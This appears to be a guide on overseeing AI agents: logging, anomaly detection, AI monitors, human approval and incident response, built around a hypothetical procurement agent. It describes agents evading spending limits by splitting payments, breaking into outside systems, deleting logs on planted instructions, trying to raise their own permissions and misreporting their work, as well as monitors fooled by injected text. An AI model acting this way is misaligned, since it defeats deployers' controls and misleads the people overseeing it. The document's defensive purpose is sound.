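### What to record, and how to join the records

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal processes. This includes prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, and changes to identities and privileges. They also want human-readable logs that show which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

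A deployer can do most of this, because the scaffolding and the gateway already handle the prompts and tool calls. Internal reasoning is harder to record. Many models produce working notes before they act, but Dziemian and colleagues observe that the leading providers typically don't show users the raw version. A deployer that rents its model may therefore be unable to follow this part of the advice, and should focus on recording actions, which it can verify.

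The agencies also recommend unified logs for exchanges between agents, because separate logs can make it impossible to explain how a group of agents reached a decision. One way to unify them is to give each task a number when it starts and include that number in every log entry that an agent, tool or system makes for the task. The scaffolding should attach the number, since a model might copy it wrongly.

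The table shows how this might look for the false exchange rate that the identity controls failed to stop. The entries are invented.

| Time | System that made the entry | Entry for task 4817 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Mail server | An invoice for €170 arrives, and the procurement agent starts work under the purchasing manager's delegation. |
| 10:02:09 | Finance system | The procurement agent reads the purchase record, which shows $153. |
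| 10:02:14 | Currency converter | The converter returns a rate of $0.90 to the euro. |
| 10:02:20 | Finance system | The procurement agent approves the invoice as a match. |
| 10:05:41 | Payment system | The payment agent pays €170. |

An investigator who searches for task 4817 can see at once that the error came from the converter, because the true rate that day was $1.10. Without the task number, the investigator would have to match entries from four systems by time and amount. That might work for one payment when little else is running, but not for hundreds of overlapping tasks.

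Complete logs can be too large to use. The agencies warn that they are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract useful information, and recommend storage-efficient methods. The deployer can keep a short entry like those above for every action and store the full text separately under the same task number. The full text will include confidential contracts, so the deployer should restrict who can read it.

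### Detecting unusual behaviour

The agencies recommend detecting anomalies with rules or behavioural baselines. A rule describes something that should never happen, such as the procurement agent trying to edit a contract. A baseline describes the agent's normal behaviour, and the monitoring software raises an alert when it departs from that.

Suppose the procurement agent normally approves between four and ten invoices a day and reads about one contract for each. One day it approves five invoices and reads 60 contracts. It has permission to read them all, so it has broken no rule, but the ratio is unusual enough that someone should investigate. The agent could be gathering prices for an attacker, or an employee may have asked it to summarise all the paper suppliers.

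Baselines miss a patient attacker. Exposing one extra contract each working day would stay within normal variation but add up to 20 contracts in a month. Baselines also produce false alarms at predictable times, such as the end of a quarter. The agencies suggest several checks that don't depend on volume, including comparing an agent's reports with the system logs. For example, if an agent reports approving five invoices on a day when the finance system recorded six, it has made a mistake or concealed something.

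The deployer should decide in advance what each alert will trigger. The agencies want some alerts to restrict the agent's permissions automatically. For the 60 contracts, the software might let the agent keep drafting replies but hold its approvals until someone has checked the log. A false alarm would then delay approvals by only an hour, which makes it easier to set the alert to be sensitive. If there is clear evidence of an attack, the deployer should shut the agent down and preserve the records.

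### Using AI to monitor AI

People can't read everything that a large group of agents does. If a hypothetical company had 20 agents that each took 400 actions a day, and each action generated 500 words of log, the logs would total 4 million words a day. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 267 hours, or the full working day of about 38 people.

AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has published its president Chris Painter's written evidence to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Johnson, Painter told Congress that the leading companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to supervise models under test, because researchers would otherwise have to sort through an enormous amount of data.

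Johnson also reports that the Key Practices caution against relying solely on AI for this. In support, Johnson quotes practice 1.9, which is strictly about who should test the controls. But NIST, NSA and CISA devote another of their ten headings to validating and securing the monitors, so they don't expect organisations to assume a monitor is reliable.

An AI monitor reads much the same text as the agent, so a planted instruction may mislead both, particularly if they use the same model. A monitor can also be badly built. In October, METR said that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). An ordinary deployer has far less expertise in this than OpenAI and should assume that its own monitor has flaws too.

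Experts told Johnson's publication that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI works best. For the company with 20 agents, fixed rules could check all 8,000 actions, since they cost little to run and persuasive text can't change their results. An AI monitor could read the logs for behaviour that the rules don't cover. People would investigate the alerts and read perhaps 40 randomly chosen actions a day. Though small, this random sample is the only part that can reveal problems that both the rules and the AI monitor miss.

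The deployer can test the monitor by adding harmless imitations of bad behaviour to the logs. If the monitor detects only six of ten, the deployer can learn of the weakness before an attacker exploits it.

### Deciding which actions wait for a person

Monitoring usually finds a harmful action after it has happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want a person to approve actions in advance if the deployer can't easily undo them. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network transfers and the deletion of critical records.

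The agencies also specify that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could plant text telling the agent that a payment is routine and needs no review. The deployer should therefore put the rule in the gateway or policy service, which holds the request whatever the model outputs. The agent may still ask for help in cases the rule doesn't cover, and the agencies want it to stop and ask when it is uncertain.

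The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and they want a person to approve high-stakes actions as well. Agreement among agents is weaker evidence that an action is right than agreement among people. For example, three agents that use the same model and read the same falsified invoice are likely to make the same mistake. A second agent helps more if it uses a different model and a different source of information, such as the purchase record, without seeing the supplier's email.

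### The patching agent

An approval step can fail even when someone uses it. In the agencies' scenario of the agent that deleted the firewall logs, a malicious insider without IT privileges had slipped an instruction to "clean up the firewall logs" into a routine request for a security patch.

Checking the requester's permissions should stop this. But the insider may have permission to request patches, or the organisation may not have set up the check yet. Suppose that a manager has to approve each job and sees this summary, written by the agent: "Install security patch on 500 laptops and carry out routine clean-up." Most managers would approve that, because patches are urgent and "clean-up" sounds like sensible maintenance.

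The manager has approved a description of the job, but the agent's actions are what matter. A better system would split the agent's actual commands into two requests, one to install a named patch on 500 laptops and another to delete firewall logs from the same laptops. The agencies say the deletion request should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. On its own, that request looks suspicious, since installing a patch doesn't require deleting logs.

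The system should generate the text a reviewer sees directly from the commands, because the agent is not a reliable source. Dziemian and colleagues found thousands of cases in which a hijacked agent did something harmful and then gave the user an innocent account of its work.

The request should also go to someone who can judge it. An IT security officer would know why firewall logs matter, but the insider's manager might not. The reviewer doesn't need to approve each of the 500 installations separately. One approval could cover a trial on ten laptops and a second could cover the remaining 490, which would also let staff check whether the patch breaks anything before it is installed more widely.

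### The arithmetic of approval

The same hypothetical company, with 8,000 agent actions a day, has to decide how many of them require human approval. The table is based on the assumption that a proper review takes two minutes and that a reviewer can spend seven hours a day on reviews.

| Share of actions that wait | Requests a day | Reviewing time a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 2.7 hours | Less than half of one person's time |
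| 5% | 400 | 13.3 hours | About two |
| 20% | 1,600 | 53.3 hours | About eight |

Suppose the company chooses 5% and one action in 2,000 is harmful, which makes four a day. If the approval rule flags three of those four, the reviewers see 400 requests a day, of which 397 are harmless. That is about 132 harmless requests for each one they should reject.

If the company hires one reviewer instead of two, each request gets about one minute. The reviewer will find that approving everything almost never causes visible trouble, at least for a while, and that every rejection leads to a complaint from a waiting colleague. Reviews can become shorter as a result, even if the reviewer isn't lazy.

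This gets worse as the number of agents grows. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that enterprises will soon run thousands of agents, and reports that experts don't always recommend human approval as a safeguard. With 1,000 agents as busy as the company's 20, even the 1% rule would produce 4,000 requests a day, enough to require 19 reviewers.

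### Reviewers who approve by habit

The six agencies give no figures on how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. The best evidence comes from older systems that interrupt people with warnings. In hospitals, prescribing software alerts doctors to possible problems such as dangerous combinations of drugs. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on these alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of the overrides were justified because the software raised many irrelevant alerts, but a person who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts is poorly prepared to notice an important one.

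Some vendors are already moving away from constant approval. According to Heaton, Auto Mode has been the default in Claude Code since mid-August, so an automatic check now makes some decisions that users used to make. This may be an improvement where users were approving everything anyway. However, a vendor can also remove a deployer's approval step by changing settings, so staff should check after each update that the agent still stops for approval where it should.

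The most effective remedy is to ask people less often. The company could set firm rules that block some actions and allow others, and require human approval only for the few that need judgement. Cutting the share of actions that need approval from 5% to 1% would reduce the requests from 400 a day to 80, so reviewers could spend much longer on each one. More of the harmful actions may then pass without review, so the company has to choose the 1% by impact and reversibility.

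The deployer can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and a deployer could add a few harmless but plainly wrong requests each week, such as a request to approve a supplier that doesn't exist. If reviewers approve most of these, the deployer should treat the real actions they approve as unreviewed, and remove the agent's permission to take any action that the deployer wouldn't allow without review.

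## Responding to an agent incident and reporting it

Sooner or later a harmful action will get past the tests, the monitoring and the reviewers. Staff then have to stop the agent, work out what it did and tell the people it affected. The main US guidance on this, the Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, has ten practices in five stages: prepare (practices 1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10). Practice 1 covers technical controls, and practices 3 and 4 cover monitoring. The others are mostly about what people should do before and after an incident.

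### What counts as an incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". The actions must compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

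A near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

NIST's older term, "cybersecurity incident", comes from federal law. It means an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers actual or imminent violations of laws, security policies and acceptable use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or information. One event can be both.

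The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical cases involving the procurement agent.

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open a supplier's attachment, so it breaks into the supplier's server to get the file. Nobody told it to. | Yes | Yes, with the supplier's server as the target |
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to send contracts to an outside address, and it does. | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
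| The agent finds a way around its spending limit and makes a payment that should have waited for a person. | Yes | Perhaps not, unless the payment broke a security or acceptable use policy |
| The agent tries to raise its own spending limit, and the policy service refuses. | No, but it is a near-miss if the attempt could foreseeably have succeeded | Only if it posed an imminent threat |

In the second case, the agent did something its deployer didn't want, but it was following instructions that came from the wrong person through a prompt injection. The agencies therefore don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because after a prompt injection the deployer looks for the attacker and the route the text took, while an uninstructed action may have no attacker to find.

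How an incident is classified depends on its cause, which the deployer usually won't know in the first hour. If an agent sends a contract to an outside address, the gateway's log looks the same whether an attacker instructed the agent to send it or the agent did so on its own. The deployer therefore needs one procedure that works for both cases, and can classify the incident after reviewing what the agent read.

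The agencies also don't describe control incidents consistently. In announcing the practices, NSA (2026) defined these incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The leaked contracts would count as a control incident under that wording. A deployer that keeps records should use the fuller definition so that its figures can be compared with those of other organisations.

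Some costly events fit neither category well. Suppose the agent misreads a smudged total and approves $180 instead of $130. It has evaded no control and put no system in danger, but the company has lost $50. At NIST's workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon proposed a broader category, "AI-induced incidents", which covers harm from misuse and malfunction. The deployer's own plan should cover ordinary mistakes too.

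### How the practices extend NIST's incident guide

Most US incident plans derive from one NIST document, SP 800-61. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces it from a 1991 forerunner through editions in 2004 and 2012 to the current third revision. The early editions helped organisations set up an incident response team. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), treats incident response as part of the whole security programme. NIST finalised it in April 2025 and tied its recommendations to the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025).

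The Key Practices build on this guide and cite it repeatedly. They add near-misses and control incidents to the events that an organisation plans for. They also make reporting a separate stage, whereas the Cybersecurity Framework includes it under Respond and Recover. After an ordinary break-in, an organisation restores its systems to their state before the intrusion, but if the agent itself caused the incident, restoring it to its earlier state also restores the cause.

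At the workshop in May, two months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, Nelson pointed out that SP 800-61 is for cybersecurity incidents and asked which real incidents would justify new guidance. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published its report on it, IR 8621, in November. Besides the update to SP 800-61, the report's areas for future work include better monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

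The speakers were more specific about what fails. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity rejects both the view that existing plans cover AI and the view that organisations should start again. Lambros argues that the usual stages still apply, but that agents open a "crack" in each:

- **Detection.** The signs of trouble move into the model's reasoning, where ordinary security tools don't look.
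- **Containment.** Staff have to cut what the agent is authorised to do, because isolating part of the network may not be enough.
- **Recovery.** The organisation has to produce evidence about how it governs the agent, as well as repaired software.
- **Forensics.** Investigators can't reconstruct events unless the organisation saved the conditions of each run beforehand.

Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, is more conservative in the same collection. He describes the work as the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Both approaches would have the deployer keep its plan and change particular steps, so they differ less than they sound.

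NIST's plans leave a gap for agent errors that harm only a business. Raunak and Cihon described two streams of work, one on cyberattacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. A procurement agent that wrongly pays a supplier has malfunctioned, but not in a way that threatens either. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) gives this kind of event more prominence, naming losses from agents' automated transactions among the incidents that could threaten a business.

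### Severity scores, drills and a way for outsiders to call

Practice 2.1 is to establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so an organisation following the practice has to create its own scale. The agencies name two factors to consider: the uninstructed actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. A simple scale for the procurement agent might have three levels.

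| Level | Example | Who takes charge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy service refuses a request that has nothing to do with the agent's task. | The manager who owns the agent | Review it within a week |
| 2 | The agent gets around a limit, but the loss is small and no outside system is involved. | The head of security | Stop approvals at once and investigate the same day |
| 3 | The agent enters someone else's system, alters logs or keeps running after a stop command. | A senior executive | Shut down every agent of that type and warn the people affected |

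The money lost is a poor guide to an incident's severity. An agent that pays $190 after changing its own permissions is more alarming than one that overpays $1,900 because it misread a smudged invoice. The first agent has shown that it can defeat a control, and next time the amount could be larger.

The agencies call for drills and simulations (practice 2.2). The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, the non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, finds that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends discussing a scenario every quarter and also practising the technical steps.

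For the procurement agent, a tester could have a copy of the agent approve an invoice from a fictitious supplier, then time how long staff take to notice, hold further approvals and find the bank's fraud number. Staff may find that the only person with authority to stop the agent is on a flight, or that stopping it leaves a sub-agent running, and both problems are easy to fix before a real incident.

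Practice 2.3 is to create a channel for outsiders to report control incidents. It is easy to overlook because most incident plans begin with an internal alert. If the procurement agent starts damaging a supplier's ordering website, the supplier will notice first and may have only a network address to identify the source. The deployer can include a monitored contact address in the agent's emails and in the identifying text sent with its web requests, as web crawler operators have long done.

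The agencies also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. An ordinary deployer will probably hire an established firm anyway, and should ask whether that firm has ever investigated an incident involving an AI agent.

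### Saving evidence and shutting the agent down

Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. These can conflict, because shutting down an agent may erase its working memory, but leaving it running while staff copy files may allow it to do more harm.

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. For an agent that can move money, it is safer to contain it in two steps. Staff first withdraw the agent's permissions at the policy service, which destroys nothing on the agent's machine. They then copy the machine before shutting it down.

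Investigating an agent incident requires more evidence than a normal investigation. Engineers can often reproduce a software fault by rerunning the program with the same input, but a model may produce something different each time. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping the raw output along with the standing instructions, the user's prompts, the model's version and settings, and a record of every tool call. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. If the deployer rents its model, the vendor may hold some of these records and delete them on its own schedule, so the deployer should ask the vendor to preserve them on the first day.

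According to Johnson, the agencies want companies to write "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test goes offline. For a working agent, this means deciding what happens to half-finished jobs. Saul lists the awkward choices: killing an agent in the middle of a workflow, going back to an earlier model, or isolating a source of information that other systems depend on. If staff kill the procurement agent after it approves an invoice but before it marks the invoice as processed, a clerk may approve it again. Staff therefore need a list of the jobs that were open when the agent stopped. They also have to cancel the agent's tokens and stop its sub-agents, since both may remain active after the agent stops.

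### The first day after a wrongful payment

Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for $1,140. The goods arrived damaged, and the purchasing manager intends to dispute the bill. The invoice exceeds the procurement agent's $200 limit, so it should wait for a person's approval. But the finance system accepts part payments, which nobody considered when setting the limit. The agent approves the invoice in six parts of $190. The total is below the agent's daily limit of $2,000, so every check passes, and the payment agent sends the money.

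The first day might go like this. The details are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | The procurement agent approves the six parts, and the payment agent pays them. |
| 09:40 | Monitoring software raises an alert because one invoice has six approvals. |
| 09:45 | The security officer on duty withdraws the procurement agent's right to approve and holds any payments that it has already approved. |
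| 09:50 | A finance clerk asks the bank to recall the money. |
| 10:00 | An engineer copies the agent's machine and logs, and asks the model vendor to preserve its records. |
| 10:20 | The engineer shuts the agent down, cancels its tokens and lists its open jobs. Clerks take these over. |
| 11:00 | Staff search past approvals for the same pattern. They find a $380 invoice that the agent approved in two parts a week earlier. |
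| 12:00 | An investigator reads everything the agent read about both invoices and finds no planted instruction. The head of security provisionally records a control incident at level 2. |
| 13:30 | A lawyer checks the company's reporting duties and its contracts with the bank, the insurer and the vendor. |
| 14:30 | The purchasing manager tells the packaging supplier that the payment was a mistake and that the dispute stands. |
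| 16:30 | The head of security and the finance director agree that the agent will stay off, and set conditions for restarting it. |

The call to the bank comes early because the chance of recovering a payment falls quickly, while a saved log can be reviewed later. Searching for similar cases matters as much as the original alert, because one split invoice might be a fluke, but two suggest that the agent has learned to avoid the limit and that the monitoring rule missed the smaller case.

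The classification made at noon could easily change depending on what the invoice said. If it said "part payments accepted", which is an ordinary commercial term, the agent would still have made its own decision to pay in parts. If it said "settle in six payments of $190", somebody may have known the agent's limit and written the text to exploit it. The company would then be dealing with an attack and would want to know how the supplier learned the limit.

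### Deciding whether to restart the agent

Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming the agent's activity. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after being told about the relevant risks. At a company with one procurement agent, the finance director could make these decisions, so that they aren't left to whoever is most inconvenienced by the agent's absence.

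For the split invoices, the conditions might be:

1. The program in front of the finance system adds up all approvals for an invoice before comparing them with the limit.
2. A tester using the agent's credentials fails to get around the new check.
3. Staff have looked for other limits that the agent could avoid by dividing or relabelling a job.
4. The agent returns to making recommendations only, and a person approves every payment for a month.

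The first condition fixes the fault outside the model, with a new check that either adds up the approvals correctly or doesn't. A deployer could instead add a sentence to the agent's instructions forbidding split payments, which is quicker but much harder to verify. Even after 60 clean test runs in a row, the deployer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent splits fewer than one suitable invoice in 20.

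CoSAI similarly recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at key points. It also suggests trying to reproduce the attack before returning the system to use, and holding a blameless review within one or two weeks. Staff who expect punishment will be slower to report the next near miss.

### Telling affected parties, the government and the public

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Each audience needs different information on a different schedule.

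An affected organisation needs to know quickly which of its systems the agent accessed, when, and with which credentials, so it can block further access and check for damage. The first notice can consist of times, network addresses and a telephone number. It doesn't need to explain why the agent acted as it did, which may take weeks to establish.

For public statements after an agent incident, the deployer can use advice written for outages. *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (Hale, 2026) describes September guidance from CISA, the FBI and international partners on giving clear, timely and accurate information without undermining containment or a police investigation. The deployer should be particularly careful about announcing a cause, because a first-day statement that "our AI was hacked" or "our AI did this by itself" may be wrong.

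Public reports also help others learn, but Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that records of AI incidents often rely on second-hand accounts and omit details of the system involved. Turri recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to submit reports confidentially. Confidential reporting would especially suit near-misses, because a company gains little by publicising a failure that hurt nobody.

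How soon AI incidents should be reported to the government is disputed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that providers of the most advanced AI notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so the agency can coordinate emergency containment. At NIST's workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against assuming that requiring reports creates the ability to respond. The objection is fair for a full report but much weaker for a brief first notice with details to follow.

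### What a deployer has to report now

The Key Practices are voluntary, so practice 9 doesn't require anyone to notify the government. Existing reporting duties depend on the organisation's industry and the kind of harm, whether or not an agent was involved. The table lists the main federal examples, all from rules that predate 2026.

| Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
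| Banks, to their main federal regulator | A computer security incident that seriously disrupts the bank or is likely to | 36 hours after determining that it has occurred |
| Companies listed on US stock exchanges, to investors | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| Defence contractors, to the Defense Department | A cyber incident affecting protected defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours after discovery |
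| Healthcare providers and insurers, to patients | A breach of unsecured health information | 60 days after discovery at most |

Every state also requires businesses to notify people whose personal data has leaked, though definitions and deadlines vary. None of these rules is likely to cover the $1,140 payment, which exposed no data and disrupted nothing. If the agent had emailed a file of employees' bank details to the supplier, several might apply.

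The broadest federal reporting duty will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require organisations in sectors such as energy, water and finance to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and held town halls on it in 2026. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber dated 1 October 2026, still describes the fit between CIRCIA and other reporting rules as unresolved. The rule was therefore apparently not yet binding at that time, and a utility writing its incident plan should confirm the rule's status with CISA.

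Ampyx Cyber also notes that a utility may owe reports on one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should harmonise the rules by tying each report to a public purpose. That would also help with incidents involving agents, because if the purpose is to warn other potential victims, it matters little whether a person or an agent broke in.

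CIRCIA will leave a gap even when it is in force, because it requires reports only from the organisation that experiences the incident. If a company's agent breaks into a water utility, the utility has to report the break-in if it notices it. The company holds the agent's logs and may know about the break-in first, but it has no duty to report under the Act unless the incident also harms its own covered systems. The Act also excludes incidents that only threaten harm, so most near-misses will go unreported.

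### The late notice to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

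During those months the government could not take even routine steps after a break-in, such as checking what the agent had read, replacing credentials and looking for other intruders who had used the same weakness. Delay can also lead to the loss of evidence. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days will have lost the record of a 10 June breach by 8 September. The harm turned out to be small, but the portal's owner could not confirm that for itself while it mattered. The delay also hurt the AI industry, because a minor breach became an argument for stricter regulation.

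### The victims, and deployers who rent their agents

Parnes was largely right to complain in TechRadar in December that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps organisations investigate breaches, and so has a commercial interest in victims' needs, but the Medicare case supports the complaint. The advice on coordinating with affected parties does not help a victim until the operator calls. The victim also cannot require the operator to hand over the agent's logs, which may be the only full account of what happened inside the victim's own network.

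*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) serves deployers better, though they are not its main audience. It describes its practices as aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, but NSA "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them. A company with one invoice agent can use the definitions, the drills and the order of the stages with few changes. It can't do all the evidence work alone, because some of the evidence belongs to its vendor.

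CoSAI divides the duties between providers, who secure the model and its infrastructure, and consumers, who control prompts, filter outputs and detect incidents in their own applications. This division does not settle who warns the victim when an agent rented from a vendor breaks into an outside system. The deployer knows the agent's task, and the vendor may know that the same model has done this elsewhere. Until NIST clarifies these roles, the deployer and vendor can settle them in a contract, which should state how quickly the vendor must preserve and hand over records, whether it must tell the deployer about similar incidents at other customers, and which of them contacts the victim.

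An organisation that finds someone else's agent in its systems can treat it like any other intruder by cutting off its access, saving the logs before they expire and reporting the intrusion to CISA. It should also check the agent's requests for a company name or contact address, because the deployer may not know where its agent is.

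## Showing that the guidance has been followed, and who can require it

The Careful Adoption guidance and the Key Practices are voluntary, so no federal inspector will check whether the procurement agent's deployer has followed them. A customer, regulator, insurer or judge may still ask whether it did, most likely after a payment has gone wrong. Federal agencies and their suppliers have less choice, because binding security rules already cover their systems.

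### How voluntary advice can bind a private company

The simplest way to make the Careful Adoption guidance binding is through a contract. If the deployer promises a customer that it will follow the guidance, ignoring it becomes a breach. But it would be wiser for the contract to list the measures the two sides want than to require the guidance as a whole, because the guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations, many of them for developers, and the two sides could easily disagree about what some of them require.

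Some regulators set security rules for their own sector. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, for example, covers mortgage brokers and other lenders that aren't banks. It requires them to limit access to customers' information, keep track of their systems and monitor what authorised users do. The rule applies to a lender whose AI agent reads loan files, whether or not the rule mentions such agents.

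Insurers ask about security before they offer cover, and a company can lose its policy if it answers incorrectly. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which it accused of misstating its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two companies agreed to cancel it. If an insurer asks whether a person approves every large payment an AI agent makes, a deployer that answers "yes" has to make sure this remains true after each software update.

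Courts decide what counts as reasonable care, and they can find that common practice falls short of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warning, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A judge could similarly decide that a deployer should have taken a precaution recommended by six agencies from five countries, even if its competitors had not taken it either.

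A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the CIS Controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors offer no such protection and disclaim liability for any loss from relying on their guidance, so a deployer that follows bad advice bears the loss.

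### What binds federal agencies and their suppliers

The table summarises the main federal rules as they stood at the end of 2025. Agencies and suppliers should check for later amendments.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires | Does it name AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), 2014 | Federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them | A security programme with risk assessments, regular testing and a yearly independent evaluation | No, but it covers information systems of every kind. |
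| Budget office memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | A yearly inventory of AI uses, with testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" ones | In passing. Its definition of AI includes "an intelligent software agent". |
| FedRAMP | Suppliers of cloud services to federal agencies | Approval against SP 800-53 controls, then continuous monitoring | Indirectly. The controls cover processes that act for users. |
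| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification | Defence contractors that handle protected information | Up to 110 requirements from NIST's SP 800-171 at the middle of three levels, and more at the highest | Indirectly, through similar wording about processes that act for users. |

FISMA also requires procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to incidents, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes. These duties still apply when an agency rents its agent from a vendor.

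It is less clear whether CISA's directives cover AI agents. In June 2026, PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reported in a headline that CISA was close to issuing a directive on AI. A civilian agency should check CISA's current list of directives before assuming that none covers its AI agents.

The budget office memorandum comes closest to regulating agents, but its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. An agent that decides disability claims would qualify, but one that pays a federal office's paper supplier probably would not, even if it could reach the whole finance system. The strictest requirements may therefore not cover an agent that is dangerous mainly because of its network access.

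Defence contractors face closer checking. Many could at first assess themselves, but the Defense Department was scheduled to require an outside assessor for more new contracts from 10 November 2026. An assessor could reasonably ask for the access records of a contractor's AI agent under the requirement to limit what processes may do on users' behalf. Assessors may not think to ask, however, because the requirement was written with ordinary programs in mind.

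### What an assessor could check

Auditors already have methods for checking whether guidance has been followed. GAO based its guide to auditing cybersecurity programmes on three decades of its own audits, 14 focus groups and a questionnaire that 18 federal inspectors general answered. NIST's companion to SP 800-53 lists the basic techniques: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the system. The table applies these techniques to the procurement agent.

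| Evidence | What the assessor does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Searches accounts and gateway logs for agents, then compares them with the list | An agent is running that nobody listed. |
| Permission records | Exports the agent's permissions from the finance system and compares them with its approved task | The agent has write access that nobody can explain. |
| Network rules | Tries to reach an unlisted address from the agent's machine | The connection succeeds. |
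| Test reports | Checks which model the testers used and whether their attacks could adapt | The vendor has changed the model since the test. |
| Approval logs | Takes a list of payments from the bank and looks for the approval behind each one | A payment has no approval, or one person approved 200 in ten minutes. |
| Drill results | Compares the problems in one drill report with those in the next | Staff found the same problem twice. |

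The assessor should start from a record that the agent and its owners don't control. For example, to find payments that skipped approval, the assessor should compare the bank's list of payments with the approval log, because the log contains only the payments that somebody approved.

Small samples can be misleading. If 5% of payments lacked a proper approval, a random sample of ten would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. For an agent that makes a few hundred payments a year, having a program check them all is easier.

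Deployers have to save much of this evidence at the time. A deployer can't show in December what permissions its agent had in March unless somebody saved a copy in March. A monthly export of permissions and network rules takes a few minutes and also helps investigators after an incident.

### Three recommendations as an auditor would read them

The Careful Adoption guidance uses general wording because it is for organisations as different as armies and software companies, so some of its recommendations are much easier to audit than others.

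The agencies recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from the trusted registry. Once it is clear which systems the rule covers, an assessor can test it almost as written by creating a new key and trying to connect with it. The related advice to compare the registry "periodically" with the running agents is weaker, because a company that did so once in three years could claim to comply.

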